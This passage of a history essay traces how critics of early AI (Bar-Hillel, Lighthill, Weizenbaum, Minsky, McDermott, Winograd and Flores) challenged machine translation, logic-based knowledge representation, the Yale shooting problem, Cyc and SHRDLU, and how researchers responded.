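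Hardly anyone remembered that half. In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) writes that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and convinced the public and other scientists that machine translation was hopeless, so that an interest in it became "almost shameful". In another history, *Machine Translation*, he says that most funding stopped for a decade. He dates the revival to the 1980s, when researchers had new approaches, including systems that relied on stored knowledge. Some researchers did eventually try a version of what Bar-Hillel had called chimerical, but the loss of funding probably delayed them.

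### Lighthill's three categories

Britain's Science Research Council had to decide which AI projects to support, and its head, Brian Flowers, asked Lighthill for an opinion. Lighthill was famous for his work on fluids and had no background in AI. In his survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, which the council published in 1973, he described his task as showing how the field looks to a lay person after two months of reading and talking to researchers. He sorted its work into three categories:

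- **Category A** is advanced automation, meaning programs and machines for practical jobs.
- **Category C** is the study of the central nervous system, including computer models of how brains and minds work.
- **Category B** is the building of robots, which Lighthill also called the "bridge" between the other two. By "robot" he meant a program or device that neither does a useful job nor helps to explain the nervous system.

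Lighthill approved of A and C in principle. He thought B was worthwhile only if it helped them, and he judged that it had failed. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, he found attempts to build a robot with human hand-eye coordination and common sense entirely disappointing, and chess programs played no better than human amateurs. He blamed the combinatorial explosion, the b^d growth of search paths, which made general methods impractically slow on anything but small problems unless someone supplied detailed rules of thumb for each problem. Lighthill expected that within 25 years A would become ordinary engineering, C would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon B. The last forecast was wrong, as robotics was thriving in the 1990s.

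The council printed the survey in *Lighthill Report* (1973) alongside replies, including those of the psychologist Stuart Sutherland and Donald Michie, a leading AI researcher at Edinburgh. The BBC also televised a debate from the Royal Institution in London, in which Lighthill faced Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory. McCarthy set out his objections more fully in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1974.

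McCarthy's main complaint was that the three categories left out AI's central purpose, which he thought was to study how problem solving works regardless of what is solving the problem. Playing chess, for instance, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. By defining category B as a bridge, Lighthill had ruled out in advance that it could have results of its own. This is a fair objection to the classification, but it did not oblige the council to fund the research. McCarthy himself described AI's practical contributions so far as significant but mostly peripheral to its central ideas.

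McCarthy answered that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and used heuristics to reduce it. That is true, but it doesn't show that they had solved the problem. He conceded that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general heuristics for theorem proving.

McCarthy conceded more in answering another of Lighthill's points, that conventional engineers had built systems that land aircraft automatically without any help from AI. He replied that those systems have radio signals to guide them and a straight runway guaranteed to be clear. He said AI would be needed to land on an unprepared dirt strip that might have cows or potholes, but admitted that it was not nearly ready for problems as hard as driving a car in an uncontrolled environment. Dreyfus made almost the same distinction, between limited and open-ended data, in his letter to The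 New York Review of Books that year.

McCarthy wrote that Lighthill "had his shot at AI and missed", and then listed what he saw as the field's real faults. Researchers had the "look ma, no hands" disease of publishing programs that did something new without explaining how they worked. Some would work only on theories they could already express mathematically, many of which he thought had good theorems but little relevance to AI. One of his examples, statistical decision theory, now looks like a poor choice. Others kept inventing general schemes, such as the General Problem Solver, and publishing predictions with dates that depended on the scheme being right. Dreyfus had made similar complaints about Simon's predictions for years, but McCarthy could make them in the field's own journal without anyone doubting his motives.

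After the Lighthill report, and before the debate over it was settled, the British government withdrew support for AI research at most universities. Only a few groups, including the one at Edinburgh, carried on.

### Weizenbaum's moral objection

Weizenbaum's ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by finding keywords in what a person typed and turning their own words into a question. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* retells the story of his secretary, who knew it was a program and still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists thought such programs might one day treat patients. This appalled Weizenbaum, and in 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Buchanan's *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) described it as a book about the immorality of giving computers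 tasks that only people ought to do.

McCarthy's review, "An unreasonable book", attributed five main points to Weizenbaum, including that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as people, and that there are things they should not be programmed to do. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum acknowledged as his own only the point about what computers should not do. He quoted his earlier statement that he saw no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence. He thought this intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns, because a computer does not grow up among people as a child does. But he had also written that it would be wrong to conclude from present ignorance that computers can never do something. By January 1977 McCarthy agreed that Weizenbaum had set no limit on what computers could do, except where a task requires understanding people, and said that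 Weizenbaum's point was moral.

Weizenbaum's objection was a different kind of claim, because building a better program would not answer it. A program that helped patients would refute anyone who had said that no program could, but it would not have moved Weizenbaum, who pointed out that lobotomy "cures" some mental disorders too. McCarthy thought that people should discuss the costs and benefits of such uses once they became concrete, and that there was little to debate while no program could do psychiatry. He was more alarmed by the suggestion that scientists might act immorally merely by tentatively adopting certain hypotheses. He believed that scientists would lose much of their value to society if they began choosing facts to support a comforting view of the world.

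McCarthy was right that the two kinds of claim need different kinds of support, but part of Weizenbaum's objection was factual. Weizenbaum feared that computer therapy would lead patients to see themselves as objects, and that this view of human beings would greatly damage the culture. Researchers could look for such an effect in patients, and it would count as a harm by McCarthy's own standards. Weizenbaum also predicted that large organizations would use automatic speech recognition to eavesdrop, which anyone can check.

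The moral quarrel also drew attention away from a scientific one. In *Book-review complaint*, a letter to Physics Today, the physicist Greenberger (1977) protested that the magazine had let McCarthy review a book that attacked his own work. Greenberger pointed out that Weizenbaum also criticized AI researchers as poor scientists. He argued that if they begin by denying that people have any qualities a computer cannot model, no fact about people can count against them. This deserved an answer, because Newell and Simon had said that their hypothesis could turn out to be false. But Weizenbaum, who ended his response with "No wonder we talk past one another," argued with McCarthy mostly about politics and motives.

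### What made a warning count

| Critic | Standing | How exact the objection was | Who acted on it | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus | Philosopher outside the field | Broad, with several claims run together | Few researchers before the 1980s | Little at first |
| Bar-Hillel | Logician who had worked on machine translation | Very exact: one sentence and the missing fact | Some colleagues agreed; sponsors cut funds after ALPAC, on grounds of cost and quality | Lost money, then new methods in the 1980s |
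| Lighthill | Eminent mathematician whom the funder had commissioned | Exact about search, loose in its categories | The British government | Lost money |
| Weizenbaum | Computer scientist at MIT | Clear about particular uses, but mainly moral | No major funder | Little visible change |

A critic's effect on funding depended on who had asked for the opinion. Bar-Hillel had worked in the field he criticized and gave an example that anyone could try on a program, yet American funding continued until a government committee compared prices six years later. Lighthill had studied AI for only two months, but his report affected funding because the council had requested it to help with its decisions. Weizenbaum had as much technical standing as Bar-Hillel, but no agency had asked for his opinion on which research was immoral.

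Changes in method are harder to trace to any of these critics. Lighthill was disappointed that programs needed so much detailed knowledge of their subject. McCarthy replied that much AI research was already working on how to represent such knowledge. Bar-Hillel had cited the same need in 1960 as a reason to give up on full automation. By 1974 researchers had accepted that programs needed knowledge of the world, but they ignored his advice to give up and made supplying that knowledge their next project.

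## Doubts about logic inside the field: Minsky, McDermott and Cyc

Researchers who agreed that programs need knowledge of the world still had to decide how to write it down, and McCarthy chose logic. Marvin Minsky, who had helped him describe the Advice Taker in the 1950s, came to think this was a mistake. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), he proposed storing common sense in larger units called frames, and added an appendix on why he thought logic would fail.

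A frame is a data structure for a familiar kind of situation, such as a child's birthday party. (The name has nothing to do with the frame problem.) It has slots for the details, and most slots contain a default, which the program assumes until it learns otherwise. A birthday frame could supply a cake and presents before anyone mentions them. If the facts fit badly, the program uses what went wrong to look for a better frame. Each frame also holds information on how to use it and what to expect next, so recognizing the situation helps settle what is relevant. But the program still has to pick the right frame, and Dreyfus saw a regress in that choice. Minsky admitted that he often described structures without saying what processes would use them.

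He complained that logic separates facts from advice about using them. Suppose a robot must not cross the road if a car is coming. It can't wait for a proof that no car is coming, because there usually isn't one. It could instead try briefly to prove that a car is coming, and cross if it fails. But this relies on a fact about the robot's own reasoning, that an attempted proof failed, and a pure system of logic makes no use of such facts.

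Minsky also objected that classical logic is monotonic, meaning that new axioms never cancel old conclusions. For example, a rule might state that if A is near B and B is near C, then A is near C. Applied enough times, this rule implies that everything is near everything else. People stop applying it after a few steps, but adding an axiom about when to stop would not remove the conclusions that the rule permits.

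Some of this resembles what Dreyfus had been saying, but Minsky did not object to symbols, and he complained that holistic alternatives never turned into technical proposals. Logicians could also try to get rid of monotonicity. In 1980 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published three logics that did so: McCarthy's circumscription, Raymond Reiter's default logic, and a nonmonotonic logic by Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle. Each lets a program draw a tentative conclusion and withdraw it later.

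### Load, wait, shoot

Many researchers assumed that these logics would solve the frame problem. Hanks and McDermott (1986) tested this assumption with a short story in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, and published a longer version in 1987. In the story, a man is alive, and someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots him. The question is whether he is then dead. This became known as the Yale shooting problem because both men worked at Yale.

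They wrote the story in the situation calculus with four axioms, where ¬ means "not" and ab(f, e, s) means that event e is an exception to the rule that fact f lasts:

holds(alive, s0)

holds(loaded, result(load, s))

holds(loaded, s) → ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ holds(dead, result(shoot, s))

holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, e, s) → holds(f, result(e, s))

The last axiom replaces the whole list of frame axioms, since it makes every fact persist unless there is an exception. Circumscription then tells the program to accept no more exceptions than the axioms force on it. Unfortunately, the axioms allow two ways of doing this:

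| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | Only exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended model | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded | Dead | The shot ends the man's life |
| Unintended model | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun unloaded | Alive | The wait unloads the gun |

Every model must contain at least one exception, because without any, the man would still be alive and the gun still loaded when the shot is fired, and the third axiom would then create one. In the unintended model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. This is an exception, but it makes the shot harmless, so there is no second exception. Neither model can drop its single exception without adding another, so both are minimal. Circumscription supports only what is true in every minimal model, so the program can conclude only that the man ends up either alive or dead.

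The axioms include no rule that waiting unloads a gun, so people dismiss the second story. Circumscription compares sets of exceptions without regard to their causes or order. Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes in Reiter's logic and in McDermott's own, and representing time differently did not help. They concluded that their result cast doubt on the hope that a simple extension of classical logic would capture an important class of everyday reasoning.

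McCarthy read an early version and thought this went too far. In a message to them, preserved in *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (1986), he said he was surprised by "the generality of your pessimistic conclusions" on so little evidence. He thought better axioms might fix the problem. A definite negative result, he wrote, would require finding a general property of the required reasoning that systems based on logic don't have, and this had happened once, with monotonicity. That seems a fair standard. By it, Minsky's point about monotonicity refuted classical logic as a complete account of common sense, while the shooting problem was an awkward case that might or might not be fixable.

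### McDermott gives up the program

By then, McDermott's doubts went beyond one set of axioms. Reichgelt (1987) counted him among those who had adopted the logicist position, along with McCarthy and Patrick Hayes. McDermott abandoned that position in "A Critique of Pure Reason", which the journal *Computational Intelligence* published with replies in 1987.

McDermott mainly attacked Hayes's proposal that researchers write down everyday knowledge of the physical world in logic before worrying about the programs that would use it. He argued that this makes sense only if much of reasoning is deduction, or close to it, and he thought very little of it is. For example, a person who sees an empty soda cup infers what probably happened but cannot deduce it from the cup. He considered six possible defenses of logicism and found them all inadequate. One was to add a "metatheory", a second set of axioms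 about how to use the first. He answered that if such axioms can do anything at all, "we might as well admit that we are programming after all."

Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, compared McDermott to a disillusioned Communist or a defrocked priest, though he conceded that McDermott was too reasonable to fit the type. Others complained that McDermott had been too kind to logic. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, wrote that he sounded like a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus and does not want to believe it. They argued that deduction can check that a line of reasoning is sound but doesn't choose which line to follow. They also rejected writing the knowledge down before building a program. Experts leave out much that is obvious to them, and Bobrow and Stefik had found that one discovers the gaps by building a program, letting the expert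 work with it, and seeing where it does something stupid.

Hewitt (1986) argued in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason* that the root problem was contradiction. One theory of a nuclear plant may imply that it is safe on a given day while another implies that it is not, and deduction works only inside each theory. Organizations settle such conflicts by debate and negotiation, and he thought computer systems would have to do the same. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott too, although he had helped design one of the logics that failed the shooting test. He argued that two agents with the same beliefs might be "competent or comatose", depending on what they want, so beliefs alone can't determine which inferences are worth making. But he thought researchers should respond by formalizing preferences and plans as well as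 beliefs.

The critics therefore agreed that deduction was not enough, but each proposed a different remedy, a weakness McCarthy noticed. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), he conceded that the soda cup example involves something besides deduction, and that nobody had yet managed to write down what people know separately from how they use it. He still called logic "the only game in town", and wrote that the only real way to beat the logicists was to find a much better method that wasn't just logic in disguise.

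An unsigned draft in his files, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), adds that an inference that is not a deduction today might become one after years of foundational work. Someone who has never studied geometry sees by intuition that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles, but people could deduce this only after they had invented deductive geometry. This is true of geometry, but the same argument allows a logicist to explain away any amount of slow progress.

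### Nilsson's defense and Birnbaum's answer

Nils Nilsson of Stanford gave the fullest defense, though a fairly modest one, in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson 1987), a draft of the article that appeared in 1991. In his account, a designer invents objects and relations that seem good enough for the machine's purposes and describes them in sentences of logic. The machine can then use these facts for purposes the designer never foresaw. Nilsson agreed that logic does not help a designer decide what to say, that much inference is not deduction, and that a machine might need several theories that contradict each other. He also thought that one could regard the "frames" in AI programs as sets of sentences, which would make Minsky's alternative largely a matter of notation.

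He took seriously the problem of endless exceptions, which McCarthy and Hayes had encountered when they formalized a phone call. He answered that scientific theories have exceptions too, and that scientists keep using a theory until they find a better one. But when a theory in physics fails, a physicist notices and decides what to change. A robot would have to do this for itself, and the logic did not specify how.

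Birnbaum replied in the same volume of *Artificial Intelligence* with *Rigor mortis* (1991). He credited the logicists with making people think about what a program knows, and with winning the argument that programs should store facts in a form they can use for many tasks. But he denied that anyone could write these facts down without regard to their use. Cordell Green had found this out in the 1960s with QA3, one of the first programs to solve problems by proving theorems. On harder problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, whether QA3 found a solution depended on how Green phrased the axioms, even between logically equivalent versions.

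Birnbaum also pressed the point about contradiction. In standard logic, a set of sentences gets its meaning from the situations in which all of them are true. No situation makes two conflicting beliefs true, so a single mistake that creates a conflict makes a large knowledge base meaningless. Attaching "unless something is abnormal" to every belief and minimizing the abnormalities can restore consistency. But the shooting problem showed how hard it is to tell what even three or four such sentences imply, and nobody could hope to check a large collection of them. Nilsson's concession that a machine may hold several conflicting theories avoids the worst of these difficulties. But it also gives up the idea of one body of knowledge that is good for every purpose, so Birnbaum seems to have had the stronger argument.

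### Solving one frame problem

Meanwhile, other researchers were repairing the shooting problem. Yoav Shoham proposed an early fix, which was to prefer models in which exceptions happen as late as possible. Under this rule, the gun stays loaded during the wait because the wait comes before the shot, and the man dies. Birnbaum restated the rule in plain English and found a counterexample. If the program is told that the man survived, it concludes that the gun became unloaded in the last instant before the shot. People who had left the room for twenty minutes would guess that someone unloaded it while they were away. Birnbaum argued that the conclusion should depend on whether we know of a cause and how likely we are to have missed one.

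*Temporal Projection and Explanation*, a conference paper from 1989, could already cite a long list of solutions, and put the wider philosophical conclusions that Hanks and McDermott had drawn outside its scope. Reiter offered one of the neatest in 1991. For each property, the designer writes a single axiom listing everything that can change it. Here ∨ means "or" and ↔ means "if and only if":

loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ (loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ unload)

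The gun is loaded after an action if the action was loading it, or if it was already loaded and the action was not unloading it. Waiting is not unloading, so the gun is still loaded when it is fired, and a similar axiom for "alive" implies that the man dies. The household robot that needed some 50,000 frame axioms now needs 500 of these, one for each property. The designer has declared the list of causes complete, so there are no exceptions to minimize. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, had developed a related method for worlds with fully specified actions. Reiter called his solution "simple" in his title but added "(sometimes)", because actions with indirect effects cause further trouble.

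Murray Shanahan's book *Solving the Frame Problem* (1997) kept circumscription but changed when to apply it. His axioms list which events happen and which facts each event starts or ends. The program minimizes these lists before combining them with the rule that facts persist. No event on the list unloads the gun, and the program can't add one later so that the man survives.

These are solutions to the frame problem in its logical sense, but they give a robot no way to decide which of its 500 properties deserve attention, and they require a person to decide beforehand what can unload a gun. Progress on the wider subject disappointed some of the people working on it. In an undated text for a workshop panel, *NRAC Panel Discussion on Theory Evaluation*, Leora Morgenstern referred to "the miserable state of research in nonmonotonic reasoning and action today".

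### Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought the real problem was a shortage of facts. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down the common sense that encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it. Expert systems of the time covered only one subject. Lenat liked to describe a skin-disease program that diagnoses measles when given a description of a rusty car. A program with enough general knowledge would rule out that diagnosis because cars don't get measles.

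Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, set out the plan in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, first published in 1987. People would first enter a large, broad body of knowledge by hand. Once the program knew enough, it would learn faster by reading, and then later by making discoveries. They thought Cyc could complete the first stage by the mid-1990s and might complete the first two by about the end of the twentieth century. They had little patience with formal purity and warned against turning AI into mathematics too early. Cyc began with frames, though its language later moved much closer to logic.

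The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith reviewed the plan in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He accused Lenat and Feigenbaum of going straight from broad intuitions to detailed proposals, without a theory of what representation or meaning is. He asked twelve questions about their position, such as whether the meaning of a sentence depends on its use and context, and whether action and a body matter to intelligence. He thought action and a body do matter, and that an encyclopedia has neither. Smith didn't estimate how far Cyc would get, so Cyc's record can't directly confirm his explanation.

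Cyc changed in line with some of these objections. Its builders gave up on making the whole knowledge base consistent and divided it into "microtheories", each consistent within its own context. Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus explained in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) that Cyc also relied on more than a thousand specialized reasoning modules because general theorem proving was too slow, which is roughly what Minsky and Birnbaum would have expected.

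In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Yuxi Liu's history, *Cyc* (2025), puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is around 120 times as many entries as Lenat expected, though an assertion can be simpler than a rule, and almost six times as much work. Liu concluded that the project had failed. Cycorp, the company that took it over, survived for decades, but all the commercial uses Liu could find relied on standard techniques for expert systems and databases, and he found no evidence of general intelligence. Cyc is a poor experiment because the project was secretive and outsiders could seldom test it. But Lenat and Feigenbaum had predicted a date by which Cyc would learn more by reading than from people typing in knowledge, and this did not happen by then or in the decades that followed.

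### Why researchers moved on

Researchers responded most quickly to the formal version of the objection. Within months of the shooting problem appearing, McCarthy's group had two new formalisms that handled it. But because the problem was a formal puzzle, researchers could solve it formally without accepting the conclusion that Hanks and McDermott drew from it. Henry Kautz, who was one of the early solvers, explained much later why he thought the approach had failed.

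Because McDermott was an insider, the field took his criticism seriously, as it had not taken Dreyfus's in the 1960s. But there is little evidence that he changed anyone's mind. Bobrow, Stefik and Hewitt already doubted logic, and McCarthy and Nilsson continued to defend it.

Rival methods probably mattered most. In *Machines Like Us*, a review of a book on common sense in AI, Kautz (2023) argues that default rules failed because they lack probabilities. When two explanations compete, the designer must add a rule to decide which one wins in those circumstances, and the number of such rules becomes astronomical. Bayesian networks, which Judea Pearl introduced in the 1980s, handle these conflicts by calculating which explanation is more likely. They dominated AI research until neural networks displaced them after 2012. McCarthy had said he would accept defeat if a different method worked much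 better, which is close to what happened.

The timing does not fit everyone, however. Many researchers had given up on general theorem proving by the 1970s, after programs that relied on what *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* called "uniform search or logistic techniques" proved hopelessly inefficient on complex problems. They turned to frames and expert systems, which were rivals of a sort but still symbolic. McDermott left logicism without a better theory to replace it, and as far as he could see, the alternative was to start writing programs.

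## Winograd's turn away from formal semantics

Terry Winograd came to think that SHRDLU, his own program and one of the best in the field, rested on a mistake about language. Even Lighthill thought the program was a hopeful sign. Winograd built it at MIT's AI Lab between 1968 and 1970 and described it in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971). SHRDLU answered questions typed in English about a simulated table of blocks and pyramids, and moved the objects with a simulated arm when asked.

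This success owed much to the choice of subject. Minsky had suggested children's stories because he thought they were simpler than stories for adults. Winograd recalled in *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (Vendelø, 2002) that he was not so sure, and they settled on blocks. Charniak worked on children's stories, and Dreyfus soon cited the result as a failure.

### How SHRDLU worked

A formal semantics is an exact account of how expressions get their meanings, usually from the things they stand for. Logicians write it as rules that say nothing about how anyone applies them. Winograd wrote his as procedures. In *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973), he proposed that every utterance is a kind of program that the speaker causes to run in the hearer. SHRDLU turned the phrase "a red cube which supports a pyramid" into roughly these steps:

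1. Choose a block, x.
2. Check that x is red.
3. Check that the sides of x are equal.
4. Choose a pyramid, y.
5. Check that x supports y.

If a check failed, the program went back to its most recent choice and tried another object. It ran the checks against a list of simple facts, such as which block was red and what stood on it, and updated the list whenever the arm moved something. It could use the same steps to carry out a command to pick up the cube or to answer a question about it.

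Actions worked similarly, in a programming language called PLANNER. To grasp one block while holding another, SHRDLU set a goal of getting rid of the one in its hand. This led to the further goals of putting that block on the table, finding an empty spot and moving the hand there. SHRDLU kept a record of these goals and used it to explain its actions, answering "why" with the goal one step up and "how" with the goals one step down.

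In Winograd's sample conversation, the user asks SHRDLU why it picked up a green pyramid while building a stack of blocks. SHRDLU replies that it did so to get rid of the pyramid. The user keeps asking why, and SHRDLU gives successively higher-level goals: to clear off the red cube, to put that cube on a green one, and to build the stack, before giving its fifth answer, "Because you asked me to."

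SHRDLU also used facts about the table to interpret grammar. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could refer to a pyramid already on a block or to a block already in the box. The program tried the first reading, found no such pyramid in its list, and switched to the second. Bar-Hillel had doubted that anyone could give a machine the knowledge of the world it needed to settle ambiguities, but Winograd had done it for one small table.

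### Why it stayed on the table

Some of SHRDLU's replies relied on simpler mechanisms than a reader might suppose. It said that the table could not pick up blocks only because "pick up" required an animate subject and "table" was labeled "inanimate". When the user asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it could not answer, because the scene contained no example and it could not inspect its own procedures. When told to stack two pyramids, it tried and failed. It also asked whether "on top of" meant directly on the surface or anywhere above, using two alternatives that Winograd had stored in the dictionary entry for "on".

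This was possible because he had listed every kind of object, property and action that could come up. Winograd called it "clearly folly" to try to give a program everything that a person brings to a conversation. He hoped that a tiny world would reveal general principles, but he ended his account with a case that these principles did not cover. Someone says, "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." "It" is probably the table if the speaker has just asked for the toolbox, and the bottle if they have asked for the furniture polish. A listener can tell which because nobody repairs a Coke bottle with tools or polishes a table that is in pieces, and because the remark is presumably meant to explain the request.

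A programmer could add any of these facts, but would first have to foresee the conversation in which it mattered. The program would then have to pick that fact out from everything else it had stored. More facts about blocks would not help with either task. By 1974 Winograd had stopped working on SHRDLU. In lectures he gave in Tokyo that March, published as *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Winograd, 1974), he called the representation of knowledge the main problem researchers faced and sketched a new approach to it based on frames.

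### KRL, Flores and Dreyfus

The sketch led to KRL (Knowledge Representation Language), which Winograd designed with Daniel Bobrow at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. KRL described a thing mainly by comparing it with a typical example, and could hold several descriptions of it, each from a different point of view.

One of Winograd's examples from these years shows why this seemed promising. The host of a party asks a friend to suggest some bachelors. A bachelor is by definition an unmarried man, but the host would not want one who has lived with his partner and their child for years. The host might well want a man who married a friend only to avoid the draft and has never lived with her. Comparing each man with a typical bachelor works better than applying the definition, but someone still has to decide which differences matter, and that depends on why the host is asking. A tax clerk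 would count the first man as unmarried and the second as married. Winograd and Bobrow tried a first version of KRL on several small programs, but it was complicated and never became the general tool they had hoped for.

Meanwhile, Winograd had met Fernando Flores, who had served in Salvador Allende's government and spent three years in prison after the coup. Two Stanford professors had created a research post for Flores so that Chile would let him leave. Before they met, the Chilean scientist Francisco Varela had asked Winograd for news of Flores, who he said was in Winograd's department at Stanford, and Winograd had replied that there was no such person. Flores gave Winograd a book on the philosophy of science, and their conversations about it led to a paper, then a monograph, and finally a book.

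Winograd also joined discussions in Berkeley with John Searle and Dreyfus, who had moved there from MIT. Searle was a philosopher known for his work on speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as promising. Winograd later wrote, in a passage that Vendelø quotes, that his conversations with Dreyfus influenced his "complete shift of research direction". Dreyfus thus won over a leading AI researcher by talking with him, though Winograd already had his own reasons for doubt.

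Winograd published two papers in 1980 that show the change under way. One was still a technical discussion of how programs might draw conclusions, and it appeared in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence* as the three nonmonotonic logics. The other was *What does it mean to understand language*. Winograd explained there that he had first tried to write a structured argument, but it seemed less convincing on paper than in his head, so he told the story of how his views had changed. He had begun by treating meaning as a relation between sentences and facts, and had come to see it as part of what people do with one another. Winograd had plenty of technical skill and still could not put this objection in the form his colleagues preferred, which counted against AI researchers' common suspicion that critics were vague because they lacked such skill.

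### Background, breakdown and commitment

In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), Winograd and Flores made their full case against what they called the rationalistic tradition. In this tradition, one describes a situation as objects with definite properties, finds general rules about them, and applies the rules to decide what to do. They thought it lay behind most work on computers, including SHRDLU.

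Winograd and Flores's simplest example is a person who asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but useless to someone who is thirsty. Defining "water" as a drinkable liquid would fix this case but fail in others, since someone worried about damp would want to hear about condensation. People understand the question because they share a background of concerns and habits, which lets them recognize why it is being asked. Winograd and Flores held that nobody can describe this background completely, because every description of it relies on more background.

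Winograd and Flores took the idea of breakdown from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. A carpenter who is hammering does not normally think of the hammer as an object with a certain weight, but notices the weight if the hammer is too heavy for the job. On this view, people become aware of objects and properties when something goes wrong, and skilled action does not start from them. A programmer, however, has to choose them in advance. If something goes wrong that the programmer did not foresee, the program has no way to find the new distinctions it needs.

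Winograd and Flores also tied understanding to commitment. *Creativity and Commitment*, a set of Rutgers course notes, quotes their statement in the book that understanding "is a commitment to carry out a dialog" in which the speaker and hearer can arrive at new distinctions. Someone who promises a report, for example, gives other people a right to complain if it doesn't arrive. They thought a computer cannot take on such an obligation and so cannot understand language. They wanted designers to stop trying to build machines that understand, and instead build tools that help people talk to each other and recover from breakdowns.

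### Does the conclusion follow?

If Winograd and Flores are right that nobody can make the background fully explicit, then nobody can build a program that understands language by writing all of it down, which is a problem for a project like Cyc. But to conclude that computers can't understand language, one must also assume that a program contains only what somebody made explicit and that understanding requires the whole background.

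The first assumption was true of SHRDLU and KRL, but not of programs that learn from examples, such as language models, because their makers never write down most of what the programs learn. Papert's sealed computer had already shown in 1968 that a machine can follow a rule that nobody watching it can state. Winograd did not think the argument ruled out all machines. He told Vendelø in 2000 that thinking is "purely a mechanical process", and that he knew of no ultimate limit on artificial intelligence. He rejected the idea that thinking about a dog activates something like a computer's symbol for "dog". His forecast that the missing science would come from biology, and not from further work on computers, now looks wrong.

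The second assumption is too strong even for people, who never share all their background. In *What Did You Mean by That?*, the philosopher William Rapaport discusses a similar worry. If the meaning of a word depends on everything else a person believes, then no two people mean quite the same thing by it, and they might seem unable to understand each other. Rapaport answers that they can negotiate by noticing a misunderstanding, asking about it and adjusting. This is close to what Winograd and Flores meant by dialog, but Rapaport thinks computers can do it too. In *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room* (2007), he argues that a computer could come to understand language much as Keller did.

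Winograd and Flores could point out that SHRDLU's question about "on top of" offered only the two meanings stored in its dictionary, whereas a person can come up with a third. This was a serious limitation of SHRDLU, but they would have needed an argument about computers in general to show that every computer must share it. Their examples all concern programs whose designers had fixed the categories beforehand.

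The argument from commitment does not have this gap, since it does not depend on how the program acquired what it knows. But whether anyone can hold a computer to a promise is a question about responsibility, which is a somewhat different subject. A program could work out what broke in the Coke story without being responsible for anything. If we decide that it still doesn't understand, then no improvement in its answers could change our minds, and we can't infer from the claim what such programs will be able to do.

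### The reviews

In 1987, *Artificial Intelligence* published four reviews of the book, by André Vellino, Mark Stefik and Daniel Bobrow, Lucy Suchman, and William Clancey, along with a response. Together they took up nearly fifty pages. Dreyfus's book did not get similar treatment until 1996.

Clancey had spent more than a decade on expert systems for teaching, so he had something to lose if Winograd and Flores were right. He nevertheless subtitled the report version of his review, *Review of Winograd and Flores' understanding computers and cognition* (Clancey, 1986), "a favorable interpretation". He was persuaded that people's knowledge is mostly an unformalized background, and that a program cannot get beyond the objects and properties someone selected for it. He objected that the book understated how much people use representations when they stop to think before acting, and that it ignored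 the practical value of expert systems. Both objections seem right. The first fits even a carpenter, who may not think about the hammer while using it but probably does draw a plan of the house.

Bobrow, Winograd's former partner on KRL, reviewed the book with Stefik in *T. Winograd and F. Flores, Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1987). Bobrow had learned a different lesson from building such systems than Winograd had. In their reply to McDermott that year, he and Stefik had treated the gaps in a program as something to find and repair, while Winograd and Flores thought the same gaps showed the limits of building programs this way.

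Suchman (1987), who wrote a review titled *Understanding computers and cognition*, was an anthropologist at Xerox and herself criticized how AI researchers described plans. She disagreed with Winograd and Flores partly about method. Anthropologists study practical action by observing people closely, but Winograd and Flores doubted that a detached method could capture the background.

In their response, *On "Understanding Computers and Cognition"* (Winograd and Flores, 1987), they pointed out how differently the reviewers had read the same book. They took this as an illustration of their thesis that a text evokes an understanding that depends on the reader's background, rather than simply transmitting information. This is weak evidence, because if the reviewers had all agreed, Winograd and Flores could have explained it by a shared background. They also defended the phrase "rationalistic tradition"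 against the complaint that it named no definite school, saying that a tradition can be powerful without having an exact definition.

West and Travis (1991) reported in *The Computational Metaphor and Artificial Intelligence* that colleagues had "savaged" the book in private comments and called Winograd a turncoat. The word "turncoat" is a complaint about loyalty and has no bearing on whether Winograd was right. West and Travis described the published reviews, including Vellino's, as more temperate but still oversensitive to criticism, and wrote that most of the field had dismissed the book as one more polemic. They did not say who made the private remarks, and the remarks suited their case because they wanted AI researchers to examine their assumptions. Clancey's review does not fit their description of the published ones.

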